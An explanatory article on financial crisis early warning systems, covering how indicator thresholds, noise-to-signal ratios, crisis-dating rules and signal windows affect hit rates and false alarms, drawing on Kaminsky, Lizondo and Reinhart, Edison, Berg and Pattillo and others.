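# Noise-to-signal thresholds in financial crisis early warning systems

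## What a crisis warning is and how it can be wrong

A financial crisis early warning system uses economic data to identify countries heading for a crisis. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a paper for the US Federal Reserve, divides such a system into a precise definition of a crisis and a mechanism for generating predictions. In the simplest systems, the mechanism is a list of indicators, measured variables such as credit growth or the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices at home and abroad). Each indicator has a threshold, and a value beyond it counts as a signal that a crisis may be coming. Most of the difficulty is in setting the threshold, because moving it further from normal values reduces false signals but causes the system to miss more crises.

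Economists mostly study three kinds of crisis. In a currency crisis, a country's money quickly loses much of its value. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counts one when a currency falls by at least 30 percent against the dollar in a year, and by at least 10 percentage points more than the year before. In a banking crisis, banks across a country are in serious distress, with runs, heavy losses or closures, and the government intervenes on a large scale. In a sovereign debt crisis, a government defaults on its debt or restructures it. The paper lists 236 currency crises, 151 banking crises and 74 sovereign debt crises from 1970 to 2017.

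One kind of crisis often leads to another. According to *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000), the Mexican authorities probably held back from raising interest rates in 1994 because the banks already had too many bad loans to withstand higher rates. Mexico lost foreign reserves, and a banking problem became a currency and debt crisis.

### Why Mexico and Asia created a demand for warnings

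The run on the Mexican peso came in late December 1994. Mexico's output fell by 6 percent in 1995, its deepest recession in 60 years, and the international rescue led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) came to nearly $50 billion. There had been little warning in market prices. Goldstein and his co-authors recount that measures of default risk on Mexico's dollar-indexed government securities jumped in April 1994, after the assassination of presidential candidate Luis Donaldo Colosio, and then stayed roughly flat until the crisis.

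In April 1995 finance officials agreed to set up an early-warning system for "Mexican-style currency crises", the Los Angeles Times reported in *IMF to Boost Monitoring to Head Off Currency Crises* (1995). By the following February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1996), this meant a proposal that countries publish timely and accurate figures on inflation, money growth and foreign reserves, so that investors could see trouble building. The warning would in effect come from investors rather than from a statistical model. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evolution of Data Activities at the IMF* traces the Fund's voluntary data standards to this episode.

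Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997. Shields (1997) concluded in *The evolving role of the IMF*, published in the Bank of England's August bulletin, that risks remained but that the Fund's reforms had left it better placed to deal with another crisis like Mexico's. By the end of the year the Korean won and the Indonesian rupiah had collapsed too. In May 1997, forecasters had expected Indonesia's economy to grow by 7.5 percent in 1998 and Thailand's by 7 percent. Indonesia's economy shrank by 13.7 percent and Thailand's by 8 percent.

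Neither investors nor officials foresaw the Asian crisis. The two largest rating agencies made almost no downgrades of the worst-hit countries in the 18 months before it, and an external evaluation of the IMF, quoted by Goldstein and colleagues, found that the Fund had "largely failed to identify the vulnerabilities" outside Thailand. Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons why market prices did not reflect the risk. The first is that published reserves overstated what Thailand and South Korea could use. Thailand had large undisclosed commitments in the forward exchange market, and South Korea had lent part of its official reserves to commercial banks. The second is that investors may also have expected a bailout, in which case interest rates reflected the credit of whoever would pay for it rather than that of the borrower.

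If prices and ratings often fail to warn of crises, it makes sense to examine the underlying economic data directly and systematically. After the Asian crisis, the IMF created a Vulnerability Exercise for emerging markets, and in 1999 its staff began tracking several models of currency crisis. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) calls the results mixed. Other institutions also worked on the problem, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks (Berg and Pattillo, 2000, *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*). The best-known method is the signals approach, from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. It treats an indicator beyond its threshold as a warning that a currency crisis may begin within the next 24 months.

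### Four outcomes and four rates

The 24 months are the signal window. A warning is right if a crisis begins within it and wrong if none does. In any month, a country's indicator is either beyond its threshold or not, and a crisis either begins within the window or does not. That gives four cells, which *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) labels A to D. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 country-months, 200 of which are followed by a crisis within the window.

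| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 120 (correct signal) | B = 160 (false signal) | 280 |
| No signal | C = 80 (missed crisis) | D = 640 (correct silence) | 720 |
| Total | 200 pre-crisis months | 800 tranquil months | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal, A/(A+C) = 120/200 = 60 percent.
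- The false-alarm rate is the share of tranquil months with a signal, B/(B+D) = 160/800 = 20 percent.
- The false-alarm share is the share of signals that were false, B/(A+B) = 160/280 = 57 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all months that are pre-crisis months, (A+C)/1,000 = 20 percent.

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm share are easy to confuse because both have B as the numerator. The rate divides B by the 800 tranquil months in which a false signal could have occurred, while the share divides it by the 280 signals a policymaker receives. More than half of this indicator's signals are false, even though it is silent in four out of five tranquil months and so sounds fairly reliable.

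The gap widens as crises become rarer. The number of false signals per correct one equals the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate (a quotient known as the noise-to-signal ratio), multiplied by the number of tranquil months per pre-crisis month:

B/A = (0.20 / 0.60) × (800 / 200) = 4/3

Only the second factor depends on how common crises are. If the hit rate stays at 60 percent and the false-alarm rate at 20 percent, but only 50 of the 1,000 months are pre-crisis months, the indicator gives 30 correct signals and 190 false ones, a false-alarm share of 86 percent. With 500 pre-crisis months, the share would be 25 percent. The indicator distinguishes pre-crisis months from other months equally well in all three cases.

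Financial crises are rare, but a long warning window makes a base rate of 20 percent plausible. Berg and Pattillo's (1999) 23-country sample contains 70 currency crises between 1970 and April 1995. Up to 24 months before each crisis can count as pre-crisis months, so as many as 1,680 of roughly 7,000 country-months, or 24 percent, could qualify. A 12-month window would halve that maximum. Banking crises are rarer than currency crises. Laeven and Valencia's (2026) *Systemic Banking Crises Database* lists 164 from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases, or about three a year worldwide.

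A signal that is usually false can still be useful. In the invented table, a crisis follows 43 percent of signals and only 11 percent of months without a signal, against 20 percent of months overall, so a signal more than doubles the estimated probability of a crisis. Counting correct calls hides this, because the indicator is right in 760 months out of 1,000, while someone who never warned of a crisis would be right in 800. Any sensible score therefore has to treat missed crises and false signals separately, and which matters more depends on how much harm each does.

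The statistical names for these errors differ between the original papers. Berg and Pattillo call a false signal a Type I error and a missed crisis a Type II error. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) reverse the labels in the notes to a chapter of their book, *Early Warning System*.

### When a crisis comes, and who is exposed to one

Whether a signal counts as false also depends on the length of the window. A signal 24 months before a crisis counts as correct and one 25 months before it counts as false, even though the country's condition may have been much the same. Reinhart and colleagues discuss the case of Brazil, where several indicators were beyond their thresholds as early as 1997 but the full crisis came only in 1999. They also point out that good luck, good policy or a credible promise of a bailout may prevent a crisis in a country that was in danger.

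A warning might concern timing, meaning that a crisis will begin within a stated period, or vulnerability, meaning that a country is weak enough for a shock to push it into crisis, whenever the shock comes. Economic theory gives some reason to expect more success in warning of vulnerability. In the earliest models of currency crises, a government's policies are inconsistent with its exchange rate, and the collapse is predictable in principle even if speculators are fully rational. In second-generation models, an attack on the currency would succeed if enough investors joined it, but nothing forces them to. Berg and Pattillo's 1999 paper describes such a country as being in a "zone of vulnerability". Economic data may show that a country is in the zone without showing when investors will attack.

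Berg and Pattillo report results from a five-variable model that IMF researchers built after the Asian crisis. Thailand's estimated crisis probability rose steadily until the devaluation. The estimates for Korea and Indonesia were high but fairly flat through 1996 and early 1997, and the Thai crisis then triggered crises in both countries. Someone watching Korea's estimate would have had reason to worry for a year and a half but could not have used it to predict the month the crisis would start.

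Edison treats the distinction between predicting timing and identifying vulnerability as "essentially a matter of semantics", and says that the purpose of a warning system is to find countries that need closer scrutiny. That reasonably describes how officials use the output, but it does not settle how to score it. A claim about timing can go straight into the four cells. To check a claim about vulnerability, researchers usually wait for a bad year, rank countries by their predicted risk, and compare that ranking with how hard each country was hit. On the 1997 crises, the signals approach did somewhat better on ranking than on timing. But a ranking can be tested only when a shock arrives, and a country that ranked high and escaped may have been vulnerable but lucky. The IMF is more cautious about its own work. Its *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes the Early Warning Exercise, which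 the Fund set up after the global financial crisis, as "not a crisis forecasting exercise".

### Fitting old crises and forecasting new ones

The five-variable model is weak evidence because one of its variables, short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, was included largely because of the Asian crisis. An in-sample test measures how well a model accounts for the crises its builders used to develop it, while an out-of-sample test uses crises that played no part in choosing the model or its thresholds. Only the out-of-sample test comes close to measuring what a finance ministry needs. The best of four models that Berg and Pattillo describe caught half of the crises in-sample but only a third out-of-sample.

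Their 1999 paper gives two reasons for the gap. First, there are few crises and many candidate indicators, so a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that matches the past by chance. Second, the causes of crises may change. Most pre-1997 models used broad macroeconomic variables, but many analysts blamed the Asian crises on weak bank supervision and poor corporate governance, on which there was little data.

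A fair out-of-sample test is hard to run. With a 24-month window, an analyst in April 1997 could not yet know whether a signal from May 1995 was true or false, so the thresholds could rest only on data up to April 1995. Hindsight can also affect the choice of model. Aaron Tornell, an economist who had co-written a study of how Mexico's crisis spread, estimated a revised version of that study's model on 1994 data alone and found that it forecast 1997 well. The original version did not. Berg and Pattillo observe that a few apparently small changes made the difference, and that Tornell had made them after 1997. They conclude that only crises that happen after a model has been designed give it a tough enough test.

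Some kinds of evidence about warning thresholds are stronger than others. Lists of crisis dates underlie everything else, because a different list changes all four cells; comparing lists shows how much of a score comes from the definition of a crisis. Fits to past crises can show which indicators behaved unusually beforehand, but they make the method look more accurate than it is. Decision theory can be used without any crisis data to work out which threshold a policymaker should choose, given the harm done by a missed crisis and by a false alarm. Comparisons of models on the same data can show whether combining indicators improves on watching them one at a time. Tests on the crises of 1997 and 2008 come closest to showing how well a system would work in practice, but crises arrive in waves, so a test on thirty countries in one bad year is closer to one trial than to thirty. Official use,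 at the IMF and in the Basel III rules on bank capital, shows what institutions do with a signal when acting on it is costly. It is also the hardest record to score, because if a government heeds a correct warning and averts the crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm.

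## Deciding which events count as crises

Researchers need a list of crisis dates before they can score a signal. A currency that loses 40 percent of its value in a month is clearly in crisis. The classification is less clear when a central bank spends half its reserves and succeeds in holding the exchange rate, or when a currency slides by 3 percent every month. For currency crises, researchers usually settle such cases with a formula that has its own threshold.

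### The exchange market pressure index

A government whose currency is under attack can let it fall, or it can defend it by selling foreign reserves and raising interest rates. The exchange market pressure index combines these responses, so that a costly defence can count as a crisis along with a devaluation. Edison builds it from two monthly series, as Kaminsky and colleagues did:

pressure = % change in exchange rate − (σe / σr) × % change in reserves

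The exchange rate is the price of a dollar (or a German mark) in local currency, so depreciation raises the index. A loss of reserves also raises it. σe and σr are the standard deviations of the changes in the exchange rate and in reserves for that country, and weighting by their ratio gives the two terms equal variance. If reserves typically swing four times as much as the exchange rate, a 4 percent loss of reserves raises the index as much as a 1 percent depreciation.

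Kaminsky and her co-authors count a crisis when the index is more than 3 standard deviations above the country's own mean. Edison uses 2.5, because in her data this gave more crises and a closer match to the original dates, and she calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary". In an invented example, the weight on reserves is 0.25 and the index has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the cutoff is 9.5 under the original rule and 8 under Edison's. A month with a 5 percent depreciation and a 14 percent loss of reserves scores 8.5, which is a crisis only under Edison's rule. A month with a 40 percent loss of reserves and no change in the exchange rate scores 10, which is a crisis under both.

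Hyperinflation needs separate treatment because a few months of runaway prices raise the mean and standard deviation of a country's index so much that a large devaluation in a calmer decade would fall short of the cutoff. For such countries, Edison therefore separates the months when inflation over the previous six months was above 150 percent from the rest, and computes an index for each group. She leaves out interest rates because many developing countries lack consistent data. *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises* (Bussiere and Fratzscher, 2002), which studies 32 emerging markets since 1993, includes interest rates, adjusts both interest rates and exchange rates for inflation, and sets the cutoff at 2 standard deviations.

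With this index, a new crisis can erase earlier ones. The cutoff depends on the mean and standard deviation of the whole sample, so an extreme month raises it for every other month. With data to April 1995, Edison found five crises in Malaysia. When she extended the data to 1999, only the 1997 crisis met the cutoff. Up to 120 Malaysian months that had counted as pre-crisis became tranquil, and any signals in them changed from correct to false. Crisis dates also changed for Korea, Thailand, Pakistan and Singapore.

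### A fixed 25 percent rule

In 1996, Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose used a simpler rule to study currency crashes in more than 100 developing countries. They counted a crash when a currency depreciated by at least 25 percent in a year and by at least 10 percentage points more than the year before. They left out failed speculative attacks because reserves are a noisy measure of central bank intervention and because many governments in their sample controlled interest rates. Since the cutoff does not depend on the sample, every crisis that Edison dated by this rule with data to 1995 remained when she extended the data to 1999.

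A fixed rule can still miss a major crisis. When Berg and Pattillo used the Frankel–Rose model to forecast 1997, they found that no country in their comparison met the model's definition of a crisis that year. The model uses annual data, and the Asian devaluations came too late in the year for annual depreciation to reach 25 percent. Edison applied the same rule to monthly data and dated a crisis in Thailand to August 1997 and one in Indonesia to September.

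The number of crises in each country also depends on the method. Between 1970 and 1999, Peru had two crises under Edison's pressure index and seven under the 25 percent rule, while Denmark had three under the index and none under the rule. The index compares each country with its own history, so a modest fall in a normally steady currency can count as a crisis, while a much larger fall in a volatile currency may not.

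Edison reran her indicators on the Frankel–Rose dates and concluded that their performance hardly depended on the dating method. This holds for the real exchange rate, which had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio with both sets of dates, but less well for lower-ranked indicators. Stock prices ranked eighth of 21 indicators and export growth twelfth with the index dates, while both ranked in the top four with the Frankel–Rose dates. Some of this change may come from the different sample, since five of her 28 countries had no crisis under the 25 percent rule and dropped out.

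### Trying to reproduce one list

Even researchers who use the same definition can end up with different dates. Berg and Pattillo applied the published rule to the original 20 countries and failed to match 14 of the 76 original crisis dates, or 18 percent. They attributed some of the discrepancy to revisions in the IMF's statistics and to each team having corrected data errors separately. Edison found 70 crises, close to the 72 she counts in the 1998 paper, but the two lists differ within countries. Argentina has seven crises on the original list and four on hers, and only two crises fall in the same month on both lists.

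The noise-to-signal ratios from the three runs show which indicators can remain useful when the definition of a crisis changes. A ratio above 1 means an indicator signals more often in tranquil months than before crises.

| Indicator | Kaminsky and colleagues | Berg and Pattillo | Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Export growth | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Growth of broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
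| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.57 |

The first three rows barely change. Stock prices, however, go from one of the best indicators in the original study to worse than useless in Berg and Pattillo's rerun, and back to respectable in Edison's. Berg and Pattillo could confirm only eight of the 12 indicators that the original study found informative. The crisis dates may not be the only cause, because revisions to the statistics also changed the indicators. But since the results vary this much across three runs that cover the same countries and nearly the same years, a difference between one indicator at, say, 0.47 and another at 0.52 means very little.

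### Lists of banking crises

Exchange rates help identify currency crises, but no single monthly series does the same for banking crises, and most lists of them rely on someone's interpretation of the historical record. Laeven and Valencia look for both distress and large-scale government intervention. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff count bank runs that lead to closures or takeovers, and also the rescue of an important bank if other rescues follow. Christina and David Romer grade distress in advanced economies from 0 to 15, using OECD reports from the time. This guards against hindsight, but users still have to decide how high a score counts as a crisis.

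Baron's *Identifying Banking Crises* compares seven lists of banking crises, which conflict even on well-known episodes. One crisis from 1974 appears on only one list, while three others record no crisis. Another is dated 1929 on one list and 1931 on two others. If the signal window is the 24 months before a crisis, moving the crisis date by two years replaces the entire window. An indicator that was beyond its threshold throughout 1928 could therefore score perfectly against one list and produce only false signals against another.

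Crises can also be identified from bank shareholders' losses instead of narrative accounts. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2018), in a draft also called *Identifying Banking Crises*, collected bank share prices for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016 and proposed using crashes in those prices as an objective measure. The crashes correspond well to panics, bank failures and government intervention. A later version, *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (2019), argues that narrative lists may suffer from hindsight, because their compilers notice the episodes with dramatic symptoms. *Banking Crises without Panics* (2020), by the same three economists, reports that quiet crises, in which bank shares fall a long way without a panic, also come with substantial contractions in credit and output. If a list requires a panic or a rescue, a credit indicator's signal before a quiet crisis would be counted as a false alarm.

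Identifying crises from bank share prices still requires judgement. Researchers must choose how large a fall counts, and the 2018 draft finds that crises unfold in bank shares over one to three years, so their start dates are open to dispute. *Historical Banking Crises* (Baron and Dieckelmann, 2019) builds on the share-price chronology by recording each episode's causes, bank failures, panics and policy responses, so users can at least see what kind of event a date refers to. Researchers have not settled on one list, and *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises* (Jiménez, 2026) uses the share-price dates in one part of its analysis and a different chronology in another.

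### How far ahead a signal may come

The researcher must also choose the length of the signal window. Edison says that Kaminsky and her co-authors chose 24 months "somewhat arbitrarily". Bussiere and Fratzscher, who chose 12, explain that a short window makes prediction more reliable because an economy usually looks worse as a crisis approaches, but that a government needs time to act. Berg and Pattillo found that the signals approach did about as well on the 1997 crises with a 12-month window as with a 24-month one.

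The length of the window does, however, limit an indicator's possible hit rate. Edison gives the example of a country with 300 months of data and four crises, which make 96 pre-crisis months. If the threshold lets only the most extreme 10 percent of months signal, there can be at most 30 signals, so even a flawless indicator can have a hit rate of only 31 percent. A 12-month window would halve the number of pre-crisis months and raise the maximum hit rate to 62 percent.

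The length of the window in which a crisis must follow an alarm has a large effect on the false-alarm share, which is the percentage of alarms that are false. Bussiere and Fratzscher reproduce earlier results for an IMF version of the signals approach, which had a 24-month window, and for a Credit Suisse First Boston model, which had a one-month window. The bank's model correctly flagged 61 percent of pre-crisis months and gave false alarms in 24 percent of other months, slightly better than the 60 and 28 percent for the signals approach. Yet 93.5 percent of the bank's alarms were false, against 70 percent for the signals approach. The samples differ, but the entire gap is due to the base rate, since only 2.7 percent of months fell within the one-month window, against 16 percent within the 24-month window. False-alarm shares are therefore comparable only between models with similar windows.

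### Recovery years counted as tranquil

Dividing the data into only pre-crisis and tranquil months puts the aftermath of a crisis in the tranquil group. Because the months after a devaluation are far from normal, this creates a distortion that Bussiere and Fratzscher call post-crisis bias. Their averages for 20 emerging markets illustrate it.

| | Before a crisis | Tranquil | Recovery | Tranquil and recovery pooled |
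|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, % above trend | 10.7 | 0.4 | −7.5 | −1.6 |
| Short-term debt, % of reserves | 118 | 83 | 110 | 90 |
| Economic growth, % | 3.9 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 4.4 |

Growth is about 2 percentage points lower before a crisis than in tranquil times. Including recovery months in the comparison group shrinks the difference to half a point, and slow growth then hardly looks like a warning. Including these months has the opposite effect for the exchange rate. Currencies are cheap after they crash, so the overvaluation before a crisis stands out more than it should.

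The crudest remedy is to drop the recovery months from the sample. Bussiere and Fratzscher instead keep them in a third state, which covers the crisis and the 12 months after the pressure index last exceeded its cutoff. They then estimate the probability of each state with a multinomial logit, a regression for outcomes with more than two categories. The hit rate is 73.7 percent, up from 66.7 percent in their two-state model, and the reported false-alarm share falls from 50 to 44.1 percent.

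The second improvement mostly disappears once all the alarms are counted. The 44.1 percent figure leaves out 32 alarms that the model issued during recovery months. With those included, 167 of 338 alarms were false, or 49.4 percent, almost the same as for the two-state model. The hit rate also rose partly because fewer months counted as pre-crisis. The new model caught 171 of 232 such months, and the old one caught 164 of 246. The lower false-alarm figure has some justification, since officials know when their country has just had a crisis and could disregard alarms for the following year. But that would sometimes be a mistake, as in Mexico, which by Edison's dates had crises in both February and December 1982.

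### How wrong dates change the false-alarm count

Berg and Pattillo point out that some apparent false alarms and missed crises may be errors in the crisis dates, in which case the models work better than their scores suggest. They did not estimate how much better, but the invented table from the last section, with its 200 pre-crisis and 800 tranquil months, allows a rough estimate. Suppose that the list of crises mislabels a fifth of the pre-crisis months, close to the share of dates that Berg and Pattillo could not match. Then 40 true pre-crisis months are recorded as tranquil, and suppose 40 tranquil months are also recorded as pre-crisis, with both sets chosen at random.

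The indicator still issues the same 280 signals, but 24 of the 120 that were correct now count as false, and 8 of the false ones now count as correct. The measured hit rate drops from 60 to 52 percent, the false-alarm rate rises from 20 to 22 percent, and the share of signals that are false rises from 57 to 63 percent. The noise-to-signal ratio worsens from 0.33 to 0.42, enough to move an indicator several places in a ranking.

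Errors that are not random can instead make an indicator look better than it is. If the compilers of a list are more likely to record a crisis when they know a credit boom came first, credit growth will seem to predict crises better than it does. Random errors of a plausible size explain only a small part of the false alarms. In this example, a perfect list of crises would remove 16 of the 176 false alarms.

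## How Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart fitted thresholds to past crises

Kaminsky and colleagues used the dates of past crises to examine how each indicator had behaved beforehand in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Nine were in Latin America, four were in Southeast Asia, and the other seven were Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Turkey. According to Berg and Pattillo, the developed countries were included partly because they had had crises. Edison notes that studies of this kind usually include only countries with at least one crisis, though she expects little bias from this in a large and varied sample. This selection helps explain the high base rate. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, calculates that 29 percent of all months in these countries fell within the 24 months before a currency crisis.

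### Fifteen indicators

The authors chose 15 indicators that economic theory linked to crises and that most of the countries published monthly. Four concern trade: exports, imports, the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) and the real exchange rate. Another three concern the country's ability to defend its currency, namely foreign reserves, broad money relative to reserves, and the gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates. The remaining eight describe the domestic economy:

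- industrial output
- share prices
- credit relative to GDP
- bank deposits
- the real interest rate
- the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates
- the money multiplier, which is broad money divided by the money the central bank itself issues
- "excess" money, meaning cash and demand deposits beyond what output, inflation and a time trend would predict

For ten of the 15 indicators, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used the percentage change over the previous 12 months. According to Edison, they chose this measure because it is comparable across countries, has no seasonal pattern and fluctuates around a stable average, whereas the level of exports or deposits mostly grows. The exceptions are excess money, the three interest-rate indicators and the real exchange rate. The real exchange rate is measured as a percentage deviation from its long-run trend, and a currency far above its trend is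 overvalued.

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart also had to decide in advance whether a rise or a fall in each indicator was a warning sign. A fall in exports is a bad sign, as is a rapid rise in credit. Theory is less helpful with the ratio of lending to deposit rates. Reinhart and colleagues point out that it could rise before a crisis because loans are going bad, or fall because banks are raising deposit rates to keep savers.

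### One percentile, twenty different thresholds

The method ranks each month's value of an indicator within the country's own history and sets the threshold at a percentile. If the percentile for credit growth is the 90th, the indicator signals in the 10 percent of months when credit grew fastest in that country. Kaminsky uses share prices to explain why the method has no single numerical threshold for all countries. A 30 percent fall over a year may be routine in a small emerging market, but in an industrial country it may mean that a bubble has burst.

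The following invented figures show annual growth in credit relative to GDP in two countries.

| Share of months with faster growth | Calm country | Volatile country |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2% | 8% |
| 20 percent | 5% | 30% |
| 10 percent | 7% | 45% |
| 5 percent | 9% | 60% |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the indicator signals when growth exceeds 7 percent in the calm country and 45 percent in the volatile one. Growth of 12 percent is therefore a warning in the calm country but close to normal in the volatile one. The percentile is the same for all 20 countries, so the researcher fits only one number for each indicator.

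The ranking uses a country's whole record, so whether a value from 1975 counts as a signal depends partly on what happened in the 1980s. An official in 1975 could not have calculated the threshold. This is harmless for describing past crises, but it means the method uses information that a forecaster would not have had.

### Choosing the percentile

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart tried many candidate percentiles. For each one, they pooled the data from all the countries, counted the four cells A to D, and calculated the noise-to-signal ratio. They kept the percentile with the lowest ratio. The example below is invented and covers 1,000 pre-crisis months and 4,000 tranquil ones.

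| Share of months that signal | A (correct signals) | B (false signals) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | B/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 320 | 680 | 32% | 17% | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| 15 percent | 260 | 490 | 26% | 12% | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 10 percent | 200 | 300 | 20% | 7.5% | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 5 percent | 90 | 160 | 9% | 4% | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The method would choose 10 percent. Kaminsky says only that the search covered "a broad range" of sizes. Across her 15 indicators, the chosen share runs from 6 percent of months for excess money to 20 percent for the ratio of lending to deposit rates.

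Berg and Pattillo describe the method as minimizing B/A, although their tables report the full ratio. Both give the same threshold, because the two differ only by a factor that depends on how common crises are:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)] = (B/A) × (A+C)/(B+D)

Moving the threshold shifts months between A and C and between B and D, but does not change the number of pre-crisis or tranquil months. The last factor is therefore constant, at 1,000/4,000 or 0.25 in the example, so the threshold that minimizes B/A also minimizes the noise-to-signal ratio.

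This equivalence does not hold when comparing different indicators. In the original study, the real exchange rate series covered 72 crises and the real interest rate series only 44. Since the share of pre-crisis months can differ between the two series, B/A could favour one indicator simply because crises were more common in the countries and years it covers, an advantage that the full ratio removes.

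### What the search found

The table combines the original ratios, as Berg and Pattillo report them, with hit rates and false-alarm rates from Kaminsky, who later tabulated figures for the same 20 countries. Her ratios differ slightly from the originals for most indicators, and considerably for bank deposits (0.7 against 1.20). The last column shows how much more likely a crisis was after a signal than in an average month.

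| Indicator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Change in crisis probability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 27% | 4% | 0.19 | +39 |
| Exports | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | +20 |
| Stock prices | 13% | 5% | 0.47 | +18 |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 19% | 10% | 0.48 | +17 |
| Output | 12% | 6% | 0.52 | +16 |
| Foreign reserves | 21% | 12% | 0.55 | +16 |
| Credit relative to GDP | 12% | 8% | 0.62 | +11 |
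| Terms of trade | 15% | 11% | 0.77 | +6 |
| Imports | 9% | 10% | 1.16 | −3 |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 8% | 12% | 1.69 | −9 |

The real exchange rate was by far the best indicator. A crisis followed about two in three of its signals, 39 percentage points above the base rate of just under 30 percent.

With a hit rate of 27 percent, it nevertheless gave no signal in almost three-quarters of pre-crisis months. Part of the reason is that an indicator can signal in only a tenth of all months, so even a perfect one could reach a hit rate of only about 34 percent. In the abstract of an early version of the 1998 paper, Kaminsky and colleagues describe the thresholds as balancing the risk of false signals against the risk of missed crises. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* objects that minimizing the ratio reduces false alarms but misses many crises.

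The indicators look more accurate when they are scored by crisis instead of by month, because an indicator can give no signal for most of the two years before a crisis and still give some warning of it. In a larger sample, Reinhart and colleagues report that the real exchange rate correctly signaled 58 percent of currency crises and exports 80 percent.

At a ratio of 1, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a signal does not change the probability of a crisis. Above 1, a signal slightly lowers it. Reinhart and colleagues wrongly describe a ratio of 1 as meaning equal numbers of false alarms and good signals. In their own results, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates has a ratio of 1.00, but a crisis followed only 26 percent of its signals, which is nearly three false signals for each correct one. That percentage is A/(A+B), which the notes to Berg and Pattillo's tables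 misprint as A/(A+C), the hit rate.

The ratio also does not depend on how early a signal comes within the 24 months. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, acknowledge that their ranking gives a signal one month before a crisis as much credit as one 12 months before. They therefore calculated separately how far ahead of a crisis each indicator first signalled. Kaminsky found that the average number of indicators signalling rose only slightly over the two years before a crisis. The number of signals is therefore a poor guide to how much time is left, though the finding could also be taken as evidence that trouble shows up early.

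### From separate signals to one probability

Currency crises in the sample almost never followed a single bad shock, so a government watching 15 indicators needs some way to combine them. Kaminsky counted how many indicators had signalled in a given month or the eight months before it, using a longer list that included foreign debt and world interest rates. The count averaged 5.6 before currency crises and 3.3 in tranquil times.

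A plain count gives imports as much weight as the real exchange rate. Kaminsky's preferred composite index instead weights each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio:

index = sum of (S_j / ω_j)

S_j is 1 if indicator j is signalling and 0 otherwise, and ω_j is its noise-to-signal ratio. With the 1998 ratios, a signal from the real exchange rate adds 1/0.19 = 5.3 to the index, one from exports adds 2.4, and one from broad money relative to reserves adds 2.1. If all three signal together, the index is 9.7. An indicator with a ratio of 1 would add 1 to the index despite carrying no information, so Kaminsky drops any whose ratio is 1 or more.

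The weights are a rule of thumb. Each weight is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If the indicators were independent, the correct way to combine these numbers would be to multiply them, not add them. This matters less because Kaminsky does not treat the sum as a probability. She sorts past months into bands by their index value and calculates the share of months in each band that were followed by a crisis within the window.

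| Index value | Probability of a currency crisis |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10% |
| 1–2 | 22% |
| 2–3 | 18% |
| 3–4 | 21% |
| 4–5 | 27% |
| 5–7 | 33% |
| 7–9 | 46% |
| 9–12 | 65% |
| 12–15 | 74% |
| Over 15 | 96% |

An index of 9.7 thus corresponds to a 65 percent chance of a crisis within 24 months. The probabilities are observed frequencies rather than points on a smooth curve, so they can dip, as they do between the second and third bands.

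If only the real exchange rate is signalling, the index is 5.3 and the probability of a crisis is 33 percent, even though a crisis followed about two-thirds of all that indicator's signals. This is probably because overvaluation usually came with other signals, which pushed the index into a higher band. A score between 5 and 7 can also come from several weaker indicators without overvaluation.

Kaminsky compared the weighted index with three others: a plain count, a count in which extreme values scored double, and a count that kept each signal for eight months. The weighted index gave the most accurate probabilities overall. The average estimated probability of a currency crisis was 39 percent in pre-crisis months and 19 percent in tranquil ones. That is a real difference, but it was measured on the same months used to set the thresholds and weights and to estimate the probabilities.

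Turning a probability back into an alarm requires another threshold. Berg and Pattillo built the weighted index from data for 23 countries up to April 1995. They tested two cutoffs on the same data, and both missed most pre-crisis months. With the cutoff at 50 percent, the index caught 9 percent of pre-crisis months, and 44 percent of its alarms were false. At 25 percent, it caught 41 percent, and 63 percent of its alarms were false.

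### Extending the method to banking crises

Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart also applied the method to banking crises, in work on what they called "twin crises". They identified 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in the same 20 countries. Kaminsky reports an average noise-to-signal ratio of 0.8 for banking crises and 0.7 for currency crises. A banking crisis was one of the best predictors of a currency crisis, with a ratio of 0.3, but currency crises did not help predict banking crises.

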